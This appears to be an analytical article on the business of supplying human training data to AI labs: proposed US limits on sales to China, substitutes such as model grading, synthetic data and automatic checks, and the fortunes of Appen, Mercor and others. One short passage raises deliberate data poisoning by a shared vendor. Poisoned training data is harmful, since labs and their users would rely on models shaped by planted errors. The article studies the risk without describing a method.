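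Hovde mostly proposes using powers the government already has. Foreign investors in vendors that handle sensitive data would have to notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews such investments. The Commerce Department could stop American developers from buying data from suppliers that a rival country controls. It could also check whether some datasets contain knowledge that existing export controls cover, such as how to make a restricted product.

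Unlike Dagher, Hovde does not want a general ban on sales to China, and thinks that much of this trade lies outside the Commerce Department's authority. The paper argues for maintaining close ties with most foreign partners, especially India's growing labelling companies, because if the United States remains their biggest customer, it can press them to improve their security and keep sensitive data away from China.

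Data poisoning deserves attention, though Hovde cites no case of it in the industry. Vendors already struggle to catch careless annotators, and someone planting errors on purpose would try harder to hide them. A shared vendor makes the problem worse because it could send the same bad data to several labs.

### Would a ban work?

Data may be hard to control because anyone can email a dataset, but Dagher argues that regulators can check vendors' sales more easily than those of a company with millions of users, because vendors have only a handful of large, well-known customers. Existing whistleblower laws also offer people who report violations of the emergency powers law a reward of 10% to 30%, from a $300 million pool, and vendors employ tens of thousands of contractors who could report a breach.

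The contractors may be less useful as informants than Dagher expects, because vendors often don't tell them who the customer is. A salesperson who handled the order is a more likely source. A ban also wouldn't stop Chinese labs from buying through middlemen for long. Dagher concedes that some data will always get through, and compares this to chip smuggling, which continues but raises China's costs.

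Another objection is that Chinese sales help to pay for American work. Sean Cai, a data consultant, told Forbes that restrictions would hurt American open-source developers, because only the two or three richest labs could afford to build their own networks of experts. For example, if a standard package costs a vendor $1 million to make and five labs each buy it for $300,000, the vendor makes a profit of $500,000. If two of those labs are Chinese and can no longer buy it, the vendor loses $100,000. It then has to raise the price or drop the package, which hurts the smaller American labs that relied on it.

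This argument is reasonable for standard packages and for companies like AfterQuery. It is much weaker for Mercor, because Chinese customers provide so little of its revenue. Mercor's accounts do not support the claim in Roko's Basilisk that Chinese sales sustain part of the vendors' business.

A ban might also speed up the growth of Chinese vendors. The local industry is still weak, which is one reason Chinese labs buy abroad. Huxiu reports that one order worth 5 million yuan passed through several subcontractors, leaving the workers with 1.5 to 3 yuan an item. The vendor labelled the first 5% carefully and padded out the rest. Huxiu also lists theft of customers' data among the industry's abuses, so Chinese labs also have reason to distrust their suppliers.

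In the short run, this weakness would make a ban more effective, because the Chinese labs would have few good replacements. Over a few years, the ban would give companies such as UniPat a protected market. Other foreign suppliers would benefit too. Palazzolo, of The Information, reports that the Australian company Appen increasingly serves Chinese model builders. A rule for American vendors would not obviously apply to Appen.

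Chinese labs that could no longer buy expert tasks would also have more reason to use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They could copy the answers of models that had already learned from such tasks. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek of distilling Claude on a large scale. A data ban would therefore work best alongside better protection against distillation, and the ban's effect would be hard to measure separately.

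Dagher reports that China's commerce ministry has also consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) about limiting the transfer of important training data abroad. Hovde adds that rules can require Chinese AI companies to use data processed in mainland China, which already limits what American vendors can sell them.

Dagher wrote in September 2026 that virtually no US law governed these sales. That autumn, Christensen's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026) covered another warning that they put national security at risk. No bill or rule restricting the sales seems to have passed by early December, when Foody was still openly confirming Mercor's Chinese business.

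## Will AI labs keep needing outside data vendors?

Vendors and their investors often describe the industry as infrastructure for AI. Peter Thiel made roughly that argument for Scale in 2019. Dagher's proposal to ban sales to China also relies on that view, since a ban hurts only buyers who can't easily get the data elsewhere.

The claim needs two conditions to be testable. Many labs' next models would have to be clearly worse without vendors, and replacing the vendors would have to be slow or costly, for instance by taking more than a year. A data centre's electricity supply meets both conditions, unlike its caterer, which the centre could do without or quickly replace. The result may depend on whether a lab has to replace one vendor or all of them.

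### Models that grade models

In December 2022, Anthropic published an early substitute for human judgements. *Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, describes training a chatbot to handle harmful requests without people labelling the harmful replies. The model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer against a written principle and rewrote it. The researchers then trained the model on the rewritten answers.

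Next, the model wrote two replies to each request. A second model, prompted with one of 16 principles, estimated the probability that each reply was better. If it gave reply A 80%, the reward model was trained on that figure much as if 80 of 100 annotators had chosen A. Under the usual formula for preference data, an 80% preference corresponds to a gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, between the two replies' scores.

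Anthropic still needed people for much of the work. It used human preferences to train the model to be helpful, people had written about 42,000 of the 183,000 harmful prompts, and crowd workers compared the finished models.

Labs now often have a model grade answers against a rubric that an expert wrote, so experts do much less of the work. Suppose lawyers take eight hours to write and review a contract task, and the lab's model attempts it 128 times. At 15 minutes per attempt, a lawyer would need another 32 hours to grade them all. If a model grades them instead, the lab pays for eight hours of legal work rather than 40. Vendors' sales have risen steeply even though models took over most of this grading.

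Labs still pay for the rubric, largely for the reason Foody gave, that a model cannot reliably list its own mistakes.

### Data that models write

In March 2023 researchers at Stanford University built a small chatbot, Alpaca, with training data that cost less than $500. They started from 175 tasks that people had written, and had an OpenAI model produce 52,000 similar tasks with answers. In a blind comparison by the researchers, Alpaca beat the OpenAI model 90 times and lost 89 times. A year earlier, OpenAI had needed contractors to produce about 13,000 demonstrations for InstructGPT.

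But the OpenAI model had learned from contractors, so Alpaca benefited from human work that OpenAI had paid for. Copying works well for a developer that is behind, but the lab with the best model has no better one to copy. If that lab trains on its own model's answers without filtering them, it mostly reinforces what the model already does, so it needs some way to pick out the good answers.

Some Chinese vendors have experts put their names to model-written data, according to 硅星人Pro. That would be pointless unless buyers paid more for human work. It also means labs are probably buying some "expert data" that they could have generated themselves.

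### Tasks that a program can check

For mathematics and much of programming, a program can do the filtering. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model whose reinforcement learning used no human demonstrations. A program checked the model's final answers against known answers, or ran its code against tests, and rewarded correct results. The model's score on a hard American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71% during this training.

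R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. For its main release, DeepSeek added a few thousand worked solutions to the training data, most drafted by models and tidied by people. This took far less human work than InstructGPT.

Automatic checks are reliable only if the tests behind them are sound. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming tasks that developers hired by OpenAI screened by hand. 硅星人Pro reports that OpenAI later stopped using it after examining 138 of the tasks and finding serious problems in 59.4%. OpenAI had chosen tasks that models often failed, so the share across all 500 is probably lower. Still, the set contained dozens of faulty tasks despite the screening, and programming is the easiest field to check.

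Some researchers think RL environments could replace human feedback for certain kinds of work, according to 茄子. These environments replace the person who judges each attempt, but labs still often pay vendors to build them and write the tasks. Vendors therefore now sell automatic checking, which also threatens their older products.

### Choosing data automatically

DatologyAI, a California startup, sells software that chooses which parts of a large dataset a model should train on. Ari Morcos, one of its founders, had earlier worked on the idea in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, a 2022 paper he wrote with Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues.

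Their method groups similar pictures without using any labels. Pictures near the middle of a group are typical and therefore easy, while those far from it are unusual and hard. Training on the hard pictures teaches a model more per picture when data is plentiful, but a developer with little data does better to keep the easy ones. The researchers could drop about a fifth of ImageNet's training pictures without losing accuracy.

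A customer that selected pictures this way before labelling them would need about a fifth fewer labels. That would matter to a buyer of a million bounding boxes, but much less to a lab ordering 400 legal tasks that still have to be written. DatologyAI works largely with the enormous collections of text and images that models learn from before post-training, and labs don't hire lawyers to write those. Of all the substitutes, data selection takes the least business from companies like Mercor.

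### Hiring annotators directly

A lab can also employ annotators directly instead of using a vendor. xAI built the best-known in-house team, but in September 2025 it laid off at least 500 of its annotators, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025). Those laid off were generalist "AI tutors", about a third of the 1,500-person team, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off 500 Employees Tasked With Training Grok*.

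xAI said at the time that it would increase its team of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields such as medicine and finance. By June 2026 it had paused hiring for that team too, according to Miller (2026), in *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure*. Miller's report is the only evidence of the pause and comes from a minor site, but it is a reason to doubt that the tenfold expansion happened.

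A lab that employs annotators itself may have to keep paying them after it stops needing their work. xAI cut off the 500 workers' access to its systems immediately but paid them until their contracts ended or until 30 November, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025). At an assumed $40 an hour for 40 hours a week, 11 weeks' pay for 500 people comes to almost $9 million. By contrast, Mercor's contractors simply lost the work when it closed its Musen project.

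*How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025) quotes a Time magazine figure that matches Hovde's estimate of about $1 billion a year for each leading lab, so this may be one estimate that several people have repeated. If a lab spends that much with vendors whose gross margin is one-third, annotators receive $667 million and the vendors keep $333 million. If the lab could do the recruiting, payroll and checking itself for $200 million, it would save $133 million a year. That saving would disappear if it also had to pay the annotators for idle time equal to a fifth of the hours they worked.

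Idle time of that size is plausible because labs' needs are uneven. A vendor takes less risk in employing people because it can assign them to other customers. Handshake, for example, has hired about 800 experts full time, according to Huxiu. At 2,000 hours each, they would supply 1.6 million hours a year, less than Mercor's experts worked in a single quarter.

Lu also cites a Mordor Intelligence estimate that outside providers do 69% of all data labelling, and that this part of the market is growing by about 30% a year. Mordor's figure for total market size is implausibly small, so the 69% is only a rough guide. But the growth rate gives no sign that labs are bringing most of the work in-house.

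### What happened to Appen

Appen has already lost a very large customer, Google. The Australian company was a leading supplier of labelled data before Scale existed, and had worked for Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, according to AIwire's *Appen Suffers Major Blow as Google Terminates Multi-Million Dollar Contract* (2024). Its shares peaked at A$42 in the 2021 technology boom, valuing the company at A$5 billion, according to Business News Australia's *Appen shares slump 41 per cent after Google terminates 83m contract* (2024).

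Appen's decline began before Google left. Mehra reports in *Appen widens first-half loss amid tech slowdown* that revenue fell 24%, to $138.9 million, in what appears to be the first half of 2023. Appen blamed a weak technology market and customers who were reconsidering their AI plans. Its revenue that year was still about four-fifths of Scale's.

On 20 January 2024, Google told Appen that it would end all its projects with the company by 19 March. Appen had no warning, according to its *Customer update and FY23 preliminary results* (2024). The only reason given in the notice was a "strategic review" by Google. Google had paid Appen $82.8 million in 2023, 30% of Appen's $273 million revenue. Appen's shares fell as low as 27 cents, more than 99% below their peak.

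Google gave itself 59 days to move work worth $82.8 million a year, which it probably wouldn't have done if Appen had been hard to replace. Appen's gross margin on the work was only 26%, or about $21.5 million, which suggests that Google could already push for a low price.

Appen survived by finding other buyers. Its revenue fell 14.2% in 2024 but rose 16% excluding Google, mostly because of generative AI work, according to Appen's *FY24 results and FY25 outlook* (2025). Growth since then has come from China. Appen's Chinese business grew 75% in 2025, while the rest of the company, Appen Global, shrank 21% excluding Google's contract, according to *FY25 results and FY26 outlook* (2026).

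Appen's two halves diverged further in early 2026. Its *H1 FY26 results* (2026) report first-half revenue of $76.2 million in China, up 80%, and $43.7 million elsewhere, down 27%. Appen attributed the fall to its traditional work shrinking faster than new work could replace it. It had also found about $12 million a year in savings at Appen Global, largely from using AI in its own operations.

Appen's revenue was $73.9 million in the third quarter, 34% more than a year earlier, according to Quartr's *Appen Q3 2026 TU earnings summary*. If the fourth quarter matches it, Appen will finish 2026 with about $268 million in revenue, almost exactly what it had before Google left. Mercor's revenue grew from about $10 million to an expected $1.9 billion in roughly the time Appen took to recover.

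Appen may have lost its traditional work to models or to competitors, and its accounts don't separate the two. Demand for human data grew enormously, but Appen, one of the best-established suppliers, did not grow.

### Does the work keep getting harder?

Foody argues that better models increase demand for specialised knowledge, because they can attempt more kinds of work and every kind needs testing. He counts more than 800 occupations in the United States, each with tasks that nobody has yet tested models on. He has a financial interest in this argument because he sells the tests, but the industry's history so far supports him. Each time models took over easier work, vendors found harder work to sell.

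Pay for the most specialised work has risen too. In October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers to train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor's average pay was closer to $73 an hour, so the top rates are a poor guide to typical pay. But recruiters would have little reason to offer $400 an hour for judgements that a model could make as well.

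However, an expert can correct a model only while the expert knows better, so demand for human answers should fall in any field where models overtake the specialists. Foody already makes an exception for mathematics and some coding. The vendors are counting on new fields opening faster than old ones close, which depends on how quickly the models they help to train improve.

Foody's other argument, like Hiremath's, is about rules that exist only inside one business, such as a bank's requirement for a second signature on expense claims above $5,000. A lab could not get this knowledge by hiring more annotators, since it belongs to the bank.

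Mercor expects labs to supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, according to 茄子, down from about 91% in the first half of 2026. If that happened, vendors could thrive even after labs stopped buying. Banks would then depend on them instead, and their success would no longer support the claim that vendors are infrastructure for AI labs.

### One vendor or the whole industry

The sales figures of five vendors show how differently the two kinds of dependence have turned out.

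| Vendor | 2024 revenue | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion (estimate) | $1.4 billion in 2025 |
| Scale | $870 million | Just under $1 billion in 2025 |
| Appen | $234 million | $270–300 million, forecast for 2026 |
| Mercor | About $10 million | $1.9 billion, expected for 2026 |
| Handshake | No data sales | $1.1 billion run rate, April 2026 (estimate) |

Together the five took in about $2.3 billion in 2024 and about $5.7 billion on the latest figures. These totals mix full years, a forecast and a run rate, and include some sales to other customers, but the growth is too large for these factors alone to explain. Six labs spending about $1 billion each would account for roughly all of the $5.7 billion, so the common estimate of lab spending is believable, but Mercor's growth since the summer may have made that estimate too low.

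Almost nine-tenths of the increase went to Mercor and Handshake, which had sold hardly any training data in 2024. Labs clearly wanted much more human data and were willing to buy it from companies they had barely dealt with before.

There is strong evidence that AI labs do not depend on any single vendor. Google dropped Appen in two months, and labs began leaving Scale within days of the Meta deal. Meta's break with Mercor is even better evidence, because Mercor was by then the largest vendor. Meta paused its contracts after the breach in the spring of 2026 and had not resumed them by July, yet it released an improved model that month and its most capable ones in October. It could fall back on Scale and other suppliers, and nearly every large lab has alternatives too.

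No lab is known to have tried doing without outside vendors entirely, so the evidence that labs depend on the whole industry is less direct. Labs still pay vendors a third of the price for recruiting and managing people, though they could use substitutes and have a strong reason to save the money. xAI's team of 1,500 shows that a lab can hire many annotators itself, but matching the variety of people that vendors supply would be harder. Mercor draws on tens of thousands of people in many professions, most of whom have other work and would not want to join a lab's staff.

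Even so, labs might not need long to replace the industry. Handshake began selling training data only in 2025 and was matching Scale's sales by the following spring, though its job site gave it a network that a lab would have to build or buy. A lab with billions to spend could probably do so within a year or two, but its data would be worse in the meantime.
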